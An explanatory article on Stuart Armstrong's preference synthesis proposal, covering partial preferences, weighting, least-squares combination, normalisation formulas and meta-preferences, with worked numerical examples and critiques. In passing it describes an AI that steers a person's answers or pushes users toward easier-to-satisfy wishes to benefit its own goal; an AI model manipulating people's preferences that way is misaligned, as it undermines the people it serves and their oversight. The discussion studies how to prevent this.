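# Combining and weighting contradictory preferences in Stuart Armstrong's preference synthesis agenda

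## What the procedure takes in and what it should produce

Preference synthesis is a proposed way to give an artificial intelligence (AI) a goal that reflects what one particular person values. It combines the person's many small, often conflicting judgements into a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values. Stuart Armstrong, whom the OECD's profile page *Stuart Armstrong* describes as a mathematician and philosopher, originated the proposal while working at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

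Armstrong set out a first version in a 2018 forum post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. In this version, the AI estimates how strongly a person holds each value, adjusts for how far the person's other values support it, and adds up the results. "Research Agenda v0.9", a longer plan published on 17 June 2019, also addresses the prior questions of what a preference is and where in a person to look for one. Armstrong estimated that the whole approach had a little over a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI and a 95% chance of producing ideas useful to other methods.

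### The inputs

The procedure takes in partial preferences. A partial preference exists within a person's mental model and compares two situations that differ in one respect, with all else held fixed. For example, someone going to the cinema might want a friend to come along. The mental model behind that wish contains the film, the person and the friend's presence or absence, and almost nothing else in the universe affects it, as Armstrong explained in the Future of Life Institute's interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

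Armstrong's first formal definition of a partial preference divides the variables that describe a world into a foreground, Y, which the person is thinking about, and a background, Z. A partial preference picks out two foreground values, y⁺ and y⁻, and ranks y⁺ above y⁻ whatever the background z. When Armstrong wonders whether to walk or run home, Sweden's GDP is in Z and is irrelevant as long as it stays within a normal range. He revised the definition in *Toy model piece #1*, a July 2019 post, because a pair of values cannot express a graded thought such as "the more people smile, the better the world is".

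A person's behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and rationality equally well. For example, someone who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play skilfully. Armstrong and a co-author proved that observation alone cannot separate preferences from rationality, so he looks for preferences in how people model events internally. *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, his condensed version of the plan, treats these internal models as part of a human theory of mind. He admits that calling these features of the brain "preferences" is a choice that nothing in nature compels.

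Each partial preference has a weight, which is its strength relative to the person's other preferences. For example, a mild wish for company at the cinema has a low weight, while an overwhelming desire for chocolate has a high one.

People have few preferences in mind at any moment, so the AI must find the rest by asking questions or working out how the person would answer them. Armstrong restricts the AI to one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions that do not take the person far from their present state of mind. An example is "Would you rather see this film with Alan or with Carol?" A long story about Carol's faults would not qualify, because it could make the person dislike her rather than reveal whether they already did.

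*Simple and composite partial preferences* uses the example of whether ten firefighters should enter the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic, at a 10% risk that all ten die. Someone who immediately replies that no object is worth a life is expressing a simple partial preference. Another person weighs the relic's history, the feelings of believers, the firefighters' youth and the risks they accepted with the job. The procedure should record this second answer as a collection of separate preferences connected by a chain of reasoning.

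A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or how much they should count, as when someone wishes to be more generous. Armstrong lets these alter the weights of ordinary preferences. A 2019 response, *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, questions whether meta-preferences are suited to this role, since people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. The worry is fair, and weights answer only part of it. A vague wish to follow some formal standard need not override a strong love for a particular person, but a foolish meta-preference that someone holds strongly will still do damage.

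### Four defects in human values

Armstrong considers human values changeable, manipulable, contradictory and underdefined. The 2019 agenda handles change by collecting only what a person wants at about one time, excluding tastes acquired later. It limits manipulation by using one-step hypotheticals. It also calls for removing the AI's incentive to steer the answers, because an AI that both asks the questions and pursues the resulting goal would benefit from drawing out wishes that are easy to satisfy.

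The procedure handles contradictory preferences by weighting them and adding them together. In the 2018 post's example, a person likes eating bacon and also wants to stay slim. The AI multiplies each value by its strength, adds the two, and looks for the course of action that scores highest on the total, which may well be eating bacon in moderation. Armstrong thinks directly opposed preferences are rare. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could satisfy both by combining charity work with aggressive online games.

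Armstrong considers the underdefinition of values to be the hard defect. Suppose the bacon lover has never thought about liposuction. If a description begins "lazy people can cheat by", this person will come to oppose it; if it begins "efficient people can optimise by", they will not mind. In the 2018 post, the AI considers possible futures in which the person forms an opinion without undue influence, and averages the weights they would come to hold. Armstrong meant the same average to cover changing values, but he did not define those futures and called defining them a critical problem. The 2019 agenda instead uses machine learning to group similar partial preferences and extend each group to all situations, so that a fear of being mugged in one alley becomes a dislike of violence and theft anywhere.

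### The output, and why it is a utility function

The procedure should produce U_H, a single utility function built from the preferences of a human H at roughly one moment. For example, U_H might assign 3 to an evening at the cinema with a friend, 2 to seeing the same film alone and 1 to an evening at home. The full function has to score whole histories of the world, including H's own conduct, because people have preferences such as not speaking ill of the dead.

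The procedure should remove the effects of H's false beliefs. If H wants to date someone only because H expects happiness and respect, and would get neither, then U_H includes happiness and respect, and the AI steers H away from the match. The procedure should keep H's immoral preferences, so if H is bigoted, U_H will reflect that bigotry. Armstrong's agenda does not cover how to merge different people's utility functions.

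Armstrong wants the procedure to produce a utility function, although human preferences are very far from being one. His main reason is stability under self-modification, not elegance. Suppose a diner will swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie, yet prefers mousse to maple pie. The diner could keep swapping forever, but in practice notices the cycle and stops with whichever dessert is then on the plate, so the order of the offers determines the outcome. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that people who gain more control over their own minds will face constant pressure to remove such inconsistencies, and he pointed to investment bankers who have already turned themselves into something like maximisers of expected money. He would rather fix a good utility function at the outset than let preferences drift into a bad one.

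Armstrong's other reason for using a utility function is that designers can move one between agents or situations more easily than other kinds of goal, and this one has to get from a human into a machine. The format also excludes little in theory. For example, a function that gives 1 for keeping every rule and 0 for breaking any can represent a strict rule-follower's values.

One commenter on the agenda accepted the need for a formal synthesis but doubted that a utility function was the right kind of object. The commenter imagined a robot that should be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. A test for corrigibility takes a decision process and returns a score, whereas a utility function usually evaluates a state of the world. The designer therefore has to convert between the two, and each conversion can introduce errors. The commenter also conceded that going through states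 of the world might be what keeps goals stable.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a broader objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which cites Armstrong's 2019 work among the attempts to learn the correct utility function. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so any two outcomes must be either ranked or tied, but some human choices don't fit either case. In their example, a person can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedom. The person may have a preferential gap, meaning that neither option is better but the two are not equally good. If the options were tied, adding a small sum of money to one would make it the better choice, but with a preferential gap it would not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experimental evidence that real people have such gaps, and conclude that utility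 functions represent human preferences approximately at best.

They also deny that a rational agent must close the gaps in its preferences. The usual argument is that an agent with gaps can be exploited. For example, a worker in job A who cannot rank it against job B might agree to switch, then agree to return to job A at slightly lower pay, since that too is neither better nor worse than B. The worker would find each switch acceptable but end up in the original job with less pay. The worker can avoid this loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one already turned down, a rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from recent work in decision theory.

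This undercuts Armstrong's claim that anyone without a utility function loses value. It does not help the diner, whose preferences are circular, and Armstrong's objection about order still partly holds, because the worker's final job may depend on which offer came first.

The liposuction case shows a deeper disagreement about what to do when a person has no settled view. Armstrong's procedure supplies a weight, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the AI respect the missing preference, since otherwise it will reliably promote outcomes that the person never chose. They suggest systems that rank all outcomes within a task but don't rank outcomes across tasks, which would give an AI no reason to push its user towards easier tasks. They concede that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale, and that a system with a single utility function might still be made safe. Their approach looks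 better for a tool with a narrow job. Armstrong's insistence that the procedure always reach an answer is easier to defend for an AI with wide power over the future, because such an AI will bring about some outcome even if its ranking is incomplete.

### Adequate rather than elegant

In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong sets two conditions for an adequate result. The result must not lead to disaster, as judged by the person's current values. Any strong value or meta-value must also strongly influence the result, unless the person's other values weigh strongly against it.

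Armstrong thinks earlier work aimed too high. Hedonic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and pain, gives a complete answer by ignoring most of what people care about, while the many papers on the trolley problem analyse a tiny part of ethics thoroughly. He is similarly suspicious of reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's preferences and meta-preferences all agree, because very simple preferences reach it easily and a person with no preferences is already in it. He imagines someone who wants to be more compassionate and keeps producing more compassionate versions of himself, each of which seems like an improvement to the version before. One version values insects as much as humans, the next values rocks as much, and the last removes the humans to protect the mountains.

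This approach requires many choices made by hand. Armstrong writes them out so that others can dispute them, but *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* compares the result to early image recognition, where researchers designed features by hand until much larger models with far fewer such features outperformed theirs. When his interviewer raised a similar point, Armstrong replied that engineers can check whether an image classifier is right, whereas nobody has the correct utility function to compare a synthesis with. More data therefore cannot show that the method has oversimplified, so someone has to build in the caution beforehand. This argument is a good defence of the precautions but a weaker one of detailed plans for extracting mental models, since the critic's complaint is that too little is known about those models to plan in such detail.

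### The sorting robot

Armstrong worked through the procedure on an imaginary robot in *Full toy model for preference learning*, an October 2019 post. He had looked for a real machine-learning agent with overlapping and slightly contradictory models, but found none that was transparent enough.

The robot sorts "bleggs" (blue eggs) and "rubes" (red cubes) for a thousand timesteps. Its room has four bins and a conveyor belt. The belt moves one square to the right at each step and carries anything left on it out of the room for good. The robot can move in four directions, pick up one object at a time and put it down. If it enters an occupied square, it crushes whatever is there.

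Sloppy training has left the agent with a patchwork of partial preferences. For rubes, it prefers the rube bin to the blegg bin or the floor, and the floor to the blegg bin or the belt. Its preferences about bleggs mirror these but are weaker. It also dislikes each step an object moves to the right along the belt. The strength of each comparison varies with the wording of the question, so Armstrong gives each one a mean weight and a standard deviation.

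The robot's preferences about rubes are already inconsistent. The difference in value between the rube bin and the blegg bin should equal the difference between the rube bin and the floor plus the difference between the floor and the blegg bin. The robot's direct answer does not match that sum, so no utility function fits all three comparisons exactly.

The example assumes that the AI understands the robot's concepts and can tell noise from real differences, so it tests how to combine preferences but not how to extract them. A commenter on the post raised the related difficulty that humans struggle to use a consistent scale across several orders of magnitude and do not realize it. A standard deviation measures the scatter between answers and would miss a bias they all share.

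For a person or for the robot, the steps are these:

1. Collect partial preferences and their weights at about one moment, through one-step hypotheticals.
2. Group the comparisons that concern the same thing, and generalise each group.
3. Put the preferences on a common scale and combine them into one utility function. For the robot Armstrong uses an energy-minimising rule from *Toy model piece #5*, a weighted least-squares fit.
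4. Let meta-preferences raise or lower the weights, and combine again. Values that endorse each other in a circle need a rule of their own, and so may preferences about who one is.
5. Let any preferences about the method of synthesis change the method.
6. Work out what the result implies for cases that no question covered, such as a purple cube on the belt, and check it for disasters.

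## Putting preferences on one scale

Machine learning turns each group of similar comparisons into a utility function, which scores worlds only on what those comparisons were about. In the 2019 agenda's first method for combining preferences, the AI then normalises these functions (rescales them so that their sizes are comparable), multiplies each by its weight and adds them up.

Armstrong compares this with how the blogger Jacob Falkovich used a spreadsheet to find a life partner. Falkovich split the goal into subgoals, compared candidates two at a time on each one, and turned the comparisons into scores. Armstrong's procedure also turns paired comparisons into scores, but it uses machine learning to find the subgoals.

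A commenter on the agenda doubted that current techniques could do this. For example, someone may value conscious happiness, but nobody knows how to tell which physical systems are conscious, so that value can't be extended to all possible worlds. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do it. He also wondered whether each preference needed to cover every world before the AI combined it with the others. The rule he proposed in September 2019 does not require this.

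### Fitting one function to many comparisons

*Toy model piece #5* starts from a case in which simple addition fails. A person has five preferences, each with a weight of 1: A over B, B over C, A over C, B over D, and B over E. Under the first recipe, the preference for A over B becomes a function that assigns 1/2 to A, −1/2 to B and 0 to everything else. The other four work the same way. When the five functions are added, A and B each total 1, although the person prefers A in the only direct comparison between them. B's total is as high as A's because the person also prefers B to D and E, and a further preference for B over some outcome F would make B's total higher.

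The gap between A and C is also too large. The preferences for A over B and B over C together produce a gap of 1. Adding the preference for A over C, which the other two already imply, doubles the gap.

Armstrong's energy-minimising rule treats each weight as a distance. If a person prefers X to Y with weight w, and neither outcome appears in any other comparison, then U(X) − U(Y) should equal w. When the comparisons do not fit together, the rule chooses the utility function U that makes this sum, taken over all comparisons, as small as possible:

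Σ w × (w − [U(X) − U(Y)])²

Armstrong calls the sum the energy of U. Each comparison acts like a spring whose natural length is w and whose stiffness also grows with w. If a partial preference ranks more than two outcomes, the rule averages the squared errors over its pairs of outcomes, then multiplies by the weight.

In the five-preference case, only differences matter, so U(B) can be set at 0. D and E each appear in one comparison, and a value of −1 satisfies it exactly. Writing a for U(A) and −c for U(C) leaves three terms:

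(1 − a)² + (1 − c)² + (1 − a − c)²

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and c to zero gives 2a + c = 2 and a + 2c = 2, so a and c are both 2/3.

| Outcome | Simple addition | Energy-minimising rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −2/3 |
| D | −1/2 | −1 |
| E | −1/2 | −1 |

A is now above B, and a new preference for B over F would place F at −1. The gap between A and C is 4/3, between the 1 from the direct comparison and the 2 implied by the comparisons through B. The solution also ranks C above D, although the person never compared them. C is higher only because the direct comparison with A raised it, so this ranking depends on the weights being accurate as distances.

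When the weights are unequal, the rule puts more of the error on the weaker comparisons. Suppose someone prefers a week by the sea to a week in the mountains with a weight of 4, the mountains to a city with a weight of 2, and the sea to the city with a weight of 4. The first two weights add up to a gap of 6 between sea and city, but the direct comparison gives 4. The best fit has gaps of 3.5 between sea and mountains, 1 between mountains and city, and 4.5 between sea and city. The weakest comparison is off by 1 point and the others by half a point each. If the weights were 6, 2 and 3, the best fit would place the city half a point above the mountains, although the person preferred the mountains.

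This reversal can happen because the weight measures both how much better one outcome is and how much it matters to get the ordering right. Armstrong accepts that these could differ in other agents but thinks they generally coincide in humans. One exception is that almost everyone is certain they would rather have £101 than £100, though the difference is tiny. The rule would give this preference a low weight and readily overturn it to accommodate stronger ones. Statisticians who use weighted least squares usually avoid the problem by keeping a separate number for the reliability of each measurement. The sorting robot's answers come with such a number, their standard deviation, but the basic fit uses only the mean weights.

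### Outcomes that no comparison connects

Armstrong calls two outcomes linked if a chain of comparisons leads from one to the other. Within a linked group, the rule determines the values up to a constant that can be added to all of them. It doesn't determine how one group compares with another, so Armstrong gives every group the same average. If the only preferences were A over C and B over D, each with weight 1, then A and B would get 1/2, C and D would get −1/2, and E, which appears in no comparison, would get 0. When a commenter asked why the averages should be equal, Armstrong replied that there is no information to tell the groups apart.

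In *Full toy model for preference learning*, this assumption produces strange results. The robot cares less about bleggs than rubes, so Armstrong lowers all its blegg weights by a fixed amount. Its preference for the floor over the conveyor belt was already weak, so for bleggs it disappears. The robot still dislikes each step a blegg moves to the right, so its preferences compare positions on the belt with each other but with nothing else.

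Suppose, using different figures from Armstrong's, that the belt has four squares and a blegg loses 1 unit of value with each step, including the step out of the room. Setting the averages equal then gives a blegg the values 2, 1, 0 and −1 on the four squares and −2 once it has left, while a blegg on the floor has the value 0. Common-sense values would start at 0 on the first square and go down from there. Armstrong points out that the belt values seldom matter, because the robot can lift objects off the belt before they leave. At the last timestep, however, a robot holding a blegg would gain by putting it on the left end of the belt rather than on the floor. One of the robot's meta-preferences later removes the belt values.

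The same thing could happen with a person. Someone who had compared desserts only with desserts, and medical treatments only with treatments, would get a utility function that ranked the best dessert above an average treatment. A single question comparing a dessert with a treatment would link the two groups, making it unnecessary to assume that their averages are equal. That assumption is tolerable as a default for trivial outcomes, but an AI should ask before relying on it for anything important.

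### Choosing a unit

The energy-minimising rule needs weights that share a unit, so that a weight of 2 counts twice as much as a weight of 1 wherever it appears. Armstrong thinks a person's mental exchange rates should ultimately determine this common scale. A mental exchange rate is the amount of one good that someone would give up for another, as shown by the mental models in which they weigh the two. Where a person has no such rate, the procedure needs a formula for normalising the utility functions.

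Normalisation matters because multiplying a utility function by a thousand doesn't change how it ranks options but gives it a thousand times more influence in a sum. Armstrong gives the example of someone who is 99% confident in average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, and 1% confident in total utilitarianism, which ranks them by total wellbeing. In an otherwise empty universe, this person can create either one individual with a wellbeing of 2 or a thousand with a wellbeing of 1 each. Weighting the unscaled values by confidence and adding them gives 2 for the single individual and 10.99 for the thousand, so the person would create the thousand, even though the theory they are 99% confident in favours the single individual.

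Three of the formulas that Armstrong has examined are:

- Min-max normalisation sets the gap between the best and worst achievable results to 1.
- Mean-max normalisation sets the gap between the best result and the average result of choosing at random to 1.
- Variance normalisation sets the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, to 1.

Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets most such formulas as prices. With min-max, the unit is the most a person would pay to take control of a decision from a nemesis who wants the opposite of everything they want. With mean-max, it is the most they would pay to take control from a random process. Variance does not fit this reading because it depends on squares. One commenter asked what it means to pay in utility, and another answered that it means accepting a loss elsewhere to do better in the matter at hand.

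The choice of formula can change the decision. Suppose a utility function u gives 1 to the first of four options and 0 to the others, while v does the reverse, and u has a weight of 1.2 and v a weight of 1. Both functions have a range of 1, so under min-max the first option wins with a score of 1.2 against 1 for each of the others. Under mean-max, with each option equally likely in the random choice, each function is divided by the gap between its best result and its average, which is 3/4 for u and 1/4 for v. The first option then scores 1.6 and the others score 4, so the others win. Normalizing by variance favors the first option, as min-max does, because u and v have the same variance.

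Armstrong defends the mean-max result in cases like this. He considers it fair for a less demanding function such as v, which rules out only one option, to have more influence than u, which rules out all but its top option.

Armstrong applies the idea to two preferences about a world of a hundred people. Under the short-range preference, any world gets better if one more person smiles. Under the long-range preference, a world in which almost everyone smiles all the time is creepy, and it gets worse with each smile above 94. At equal weights under mean-max, the total rises slowly up to 94 smiles and then drops sharply. The long-range preference still limits the number of smiles to 94 when its weight is only about 1/240 of the short-range preference's. Under min-max, it would need 6% of the short-range preference's weight.

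Armstrong then reverses both preferences, so that smiles are bad but near-universal smiling is good. Under mean-max, the preference for near-universal smiling needs about 1.93 times the weight of the preference against smiles to affect the outcome. Under min-max, the two would balance at equal weights. Mean-max therefore favours preferences against a few bad worlds over preferences for a few good ones. That suits a procedure meant to avoid disasters, but it penalises a person whose strongest wish is for something specific.

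Mean-max also depends on how the options are listed. If the list in the four-option example included the first option three times under different descriptions, the average of u would rise to 1/2, the average of v would fall to 1/2, and the first option would win. Duplicates don't affect min-max. Armstrong raises this problem in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* and also objects that a random process includes actions that no agent maximising one of the utility functions would take. He suggests a random dictator as the baseline instead, which means picking one of the utility functions at random and following its best policy.

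Duplicates do not affect this baseline, but using it counts probability twice. Suppose two utility functions are directly opposed, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. The random dictator usually follows the more probable function, so that function has little left to gain and the formula scales it up. Multiplying each scaled function by its probability then turns an advantage of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1. Armstrong noticed this effect and was unsure how much it mattered, but these figures suggest that it matters a good deal.

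Armstrong had worked on normalisation with the philosophers William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord. He concluded that no method was clearly best, although min-max had the most good formal properties and mean-max appealed to him most. His three collaborators' paper, *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), argues that variance best gives each moral theory an "equal say" when a person is uncertain between theories. They formalise equal say in two ways. The first lets them derive variance, min-max and a method based on distances from the median from reasonable axioms, and the second lets them derive variance and a method based on the average gap between two options. They tentatively prefer variance because it is the only method they can derive both ways.

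Armstrong mainly objects that variance can change when a description distinguishes cases that every utility function treats the same, such as proposals that differ only in the colour of their ink.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also suggest, more speculatively, that their approach could balance goods that seem incommensurable, as when a development programme helps people but harms the environment. This is close to Armstrong's problem, but equal say is a less natural starting point for one person's preferences. A taste for hazelnuts should not count as much as love for one's children, so the weights would have to account for the whole difference in importance.

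### Whose abilities, and on what date

Min-max, mean-max and the random dictator all depend on the best outcome someone could achieve, so their results depend on who is choosing and when. Armstrong used min-max in a worked example about population ethics, and a commenter asked whether "best" meant the best a human could realistically do or the best an unlimited agent could do. If someone wants as much pleasure as possible, an unlimited agent could convert the whole universe to produce it. The commenter estimated that this outcome would be 8 billion times one person's realistic share. For a value with strongly diminishing returns, the factor might be only 2 or 100, so the meaning of "best" drastically changes the relative size of the two values.

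Armstrong first replied that either reading would work, then withdrew this and chose the realistic one. The commenter objected that two people with identical values would then get different utility functions because one was more capable. Armstrong answered that the measure should include the full effect of the person's choice, which is huge if they are about to program an AI. It is as if the AI asked whether to maximise a given utility function, and the formula normalised the difference between yes and no. This removes most of the difference between the two people, since both would have the same AI, but it also brings back the enormous range that the realistic reading had avoided.

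The method's results also depend on when it is applied, for a similar reason. Armstrong conceded this and said that the AI should apply the method once and never again. The commenter replied that people would almost certainly regret this, and took that as a sign that something was wrong with the idea. Armstrong argued that every method based on expected future value has this feature. Suppose one utility function can gain a full point today but at most a ten-billionth of a point afterwards, while another gains anything only if the person repeats the same action every day for ten years. Two days later, the first function has almost no range left, so min-max would scale it up by a factor of about ten billion. The commenter preferred to keep options open and use normalisation only as a fallback, when time or competition forces a decision. Armstrong said that min-max was better than all the alternatives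 he knew.

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a related problem with the random-dictator method. An AI that fixes the scale while uncertain about the universe's size will put almost all of its effort into total utilitarianism if it then learns that the universe is larger than expected, and almost none if the universe turns out to be smaller. Armstrong considered normalising separately for each possible size, but noticed that this gives total utilitarianism less weight in large universes, and left the question open.

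Recalculating the scale for every decision would be worse. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord show that any of these statistical methods can then lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. They would instead set the scale across all the decisions a person might face. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalisation can also lead to a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person takes seriously. An AI that maximises one fixed weighted sum over whole plans cannot choose such a series, because a plan that is worse on every component also has a lower total. This is a good reason to fix the scale once, as Armstrong proposes, but not a reason to fix it on any particular date.

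Mental exchange rates come from trade-offs the person actually makes, so they don't require knowing what the person could achieve. In the same discussion, Armstrong considered a similar method, which expresses each value through concrete examples and measures how strongly the person approves or disapproves of them. He objected that people are scope insensitive and tend to feel much the same about harm to a thousand people as about harm to a million. Exchange rates still seem the better starting point for everyday goods, with formulas reserved for stakes too large for anyone to feel accurately.

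### Learning utilities from choices alone

Developers who train AI systems on human choices face a similar fitting problem with less information, since they usually know which of two options a person chose but not how strongly the person preferred it. They often use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing A over B is 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B))). If someone chooses A three times out of four, the best-fitting gap between U(A) and U(B) is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If someone always chooses £101 over £100, the fitted gap grows without limit unless the developer constrains it. Because the model's estimates of strength are based on consistency, they exaggerate small but certain preferences, which Armstrong's rule overturns too readily.

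In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues fitted a related model to the choices of AI systems. They asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and gave each outcome an average utility and a variance. A single utility function fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The fitted utilities implied exchange rates between outcomes, including unequal values for human lives in different countries. Fitting one function to many comparisons is therefore practical, at least when the subject can answer thousands of questions without tiring. It can also expose trade-offs that few people would defend if someone stated them outright.

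A utility function can fit the recorded preferences well and still be unsafe to pursue. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training AI with human feedback, describes this mismatch in reward models, which score a system's answers during training. Developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, not to produce good behaviour in the system that learns from it. Armstrong's rule likewise minimises the error on recorded comparisons. If an outcome appears in only one comparison, the rule can match the person's judgement exactly, so even a wildly mistaken judgement adds nothing to the energy.

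## Settling conflicts, loops and preferences about oneself

Armstrong's default for conflicting preferences is a weighted sum, which keeps both preferences and doesn't require deciding which is the person's true one. The sum produces a compromise only when a moderate option satisfies both preferences well enough. In the bacon example from *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, always eating bacon scores 1 for bacon and 0 for slimness, and never eating it scores the reverse. Suppose bacon has a weight of 6 and slimness a weight of 4. If eating bacon every other day brings most of the pleasure and does little of the harm, scoring 0.8 on both, its total is 8, which beats 6 for always and 4 for never. If it scores only 0.5 on both, its total is 5, and the AI chooses bacon every day.

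Armstrong also distinguishes opposing a goal from not wanting to have it. Someone who wants to be fat opposes slimness. Someone who thinks "I'm not worried about my weight" wants slimness to stop counting but doesn't want to get fatter. The AI records such attitudes as endorsements, numbers from −1 to 1 that measure how far one value counts for or against a goal or another value. A negative endorsement can reduce a goal's weight to zero but no further. If slimness has a weight of 5 and the wish not to care has a weight of 8, the weight of slimness falls to zero and the AI ignores the person's figure. Plain subtraction would give −3, and the AI would try to make the person fatter.

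### Keeping every view in population ethics

In January 2019, Armstrong applied the default to an imagined person who has never thought hard about population ethics. This person leans vaguely towards total utilitarianism, has some egalitarian views, remembers good and bad societies from history and fiction, and likes simple theories.

The AI works out how the person would react to the mere addition argument. It starts from the claim that adding people with lives worth living does not make a world worse, and leads step by step to the "repugnant conclusion" that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. The person accepts the argument but recoils from the conclusion.

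Armstrong keeps both reactions. Because the person likes simple theories, the argument adds weight to total utilitarianism. But it would not persuade an egalitarian, so only part of the weight on simplicity is added. Suppose total utilitarianism has a weight of 4, egalitarianism 2 and simplicity 3. Two thirds of the weight on simplicity goes to total utilitarianism, raising its weight to 6. The remembered examples supply a third utility function, which mainly gives priority to the worst off. Under the combined function, a large rise in total wellbeing outweighs a slight increase in inequality, but worlds that maximise one of the three functions and do badly on the others score poorly.

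Armstrong argues that keeping a weak preference does little harm, because it rarely changes a decision, while most AI catastrophes involve utility functions that are too simple. But he made some of the choices in this example by hand. If the AI had tested the argument against the person's remembered examples, the argument would have failed and added nothing. Armstrong let it count because it sounds persuasive even to people whose other preferences should lead them to reject it. That is a poor reason, because the restriction to one-step hypotheticals is meant to stop persuasion from creating preferences.

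A weighted sum that keeps every preference can't satisfy people who reject compromise itself. Armstrong has the impression that certain total utilitarians, for example, strongly prefer a pure version of their theory to a mixture of 99.99% total utilitarianism and 0.01% something else.

The AI can also explain a contradiction to the person and ask for a verdict. Armstrong would treat the verdict as strong evidence if the person usually reaches it after hearing most of the relevant arguments, and as weak evidence if small changes in presentation reverse it. He expects people like himself to agree on whether the number of lives saved should dominate medical decisions, but to disagree widely about population ethics.

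### Loops of comparisons

Three preferences can form a loop even if no two of them conflict directly. Suppose someone prefers A to B with a weight of 3, B to C with a weight of 2, and C to A with a weight of 1. In any utility function, the gaps around the loop must add up to zero, but these weights add up to 6. The energy-minimising rule from *Toy model piece #5* spreads this error of 6 over the three comparisons and gives more of it to those with lower weights. If C's utility is set at 0, B's is 0.36 and A's is 2.27.

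| Comparison | Weight | Fitted gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| B over C | 2 | 0.36 | 1.64 |
| C over A | 1 | −2.27 | 3.27 |

The rule overrides the weakest comparison and also shrinks the gap between B and C to less than a fifth of its stated size. If all three weights were equal, the outcomes would tie. Armstrong likewise treats all the outcomes in a loop within a single partial preference as equally good.

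The rule can also override more comparisons than necessary. If the weights were 10, 1 and 1, A would get 4.71, C would get 0 and B would get −4.71. These scores contradict both weak comparisons, although reversing just one of them would have broken the loop.

*Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, by the blogger niplav, instead proposes changing as few comparisons as possible. Its method draws an arrow from each preferred option to the less preferred one, then looks for the consistent ranking that requires adding or deleting the fewest arrows. For a loop of three, it reverses one comparison. But because the method ignores strength, it treats the comparison with a weight of 10 the same as the other two, and it returns three equally good rankings.

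Such ties are common. In niplav's tests, preferences over four options had about 3.4 equally good solutions on average, and the number tended to rise with more options. The program is also slow because it checks every possible ranking, and there are 5,040 rankings of seven options. One reader suggested letting meta-preferences influence the repair, for example by counting a deletion as 1.5 additions. For a person with thousands of preferences of known strength, Armstrong's rule is much more practical, since least squares quickly gives a single answer for any set of linked outcomes.

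Neither method can represent a preference that depends on which options are available. For example, someone might choose A over B when those are the only two options, but B over A when C is also available.

### How meta-preferences change the weights

The sorting robot in *Full toy model for preference learning* has two meta-preferences: that its preferences about rubes and bleggs should mirror each other, and that only preferences involving the bins should matter. Both change the weights of ordinary preferences, and the AI then reruns the energy-minimising rule.

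Two of the robot's ordinary preferences, for the floor over the belt and against objects moving to the right, do not involve the bins. The second meta-preference is stronger than either, so it reduces both of their weights to zero. The belt values disappear, even though some were large compared with the meta-preference's own weight.

The wish for symmetry moves each pair of weights closer together. Suppose the robot prefers the correct bin to the floor with a weight of 5 for rubes and 3 for bleggs. Symmetry would mean a weight of 4 for both. A wish for symmetry with a weight of 0.6 would change the weights to 4.4 and 3.6, and a weight of 1 or more would make them equal. In Armstrong's example, the wish is slightly too weak to make the preferences fully symmetrical.

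This scheme gives broad meta-preferences a lot of power, because they subtract their full weight from every preference they target. Suppose someone feels mildly, with a weight of 2, that only lasting things matter. Every fleeting pleasure with a weight below 2 would then disappear. Together these pleasures might make up most of what the person enjoys in a day, but Armstrong's requirement that strong values count would not protect them, because each one is weak.

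The robot may also have a view about the method itself, such as that uncertain answers should count for less. The AI could apply this view by subtracting each answer's standard deviation from its weight before combining the preferences. In Armstrong's approach, the AI calculates one utility function this way and another in the standard way, then adds them, giving the first the weight of the robot's view and the second a default weight. The designers have to choose this default, which limits how much anyone's opinion about the method can matter. An opinion with a weight of 1 determines half of the result if the default is 1, but only a tenth if the default is 9.

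### Values that judge each other

Subtracting weights becomes harder when two values judge each other, because each adjustment depends on the other. Armstrong's 2018 method puts all the values in some order and adjusts them one at a time:

adjusted weight = own weight + sum of (endorsement × adjusted weight) over all earlier values

If the result is negative, the method replaces it with zero. It then repeats the calculation for every possible order and averages the results.

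Suppose two values have weights of 10 and 6, and each has an endorsement of −1 for the other. If the stronger value comes first, its weight stays at 10 and the weaker one's falls to 0. If the weaker value comes first, its weight stays at 6 and the stronger one's falls to 4. Averaged over the two orders, the stronger value has a weight of 7 and the weaker one has a weight of 3.

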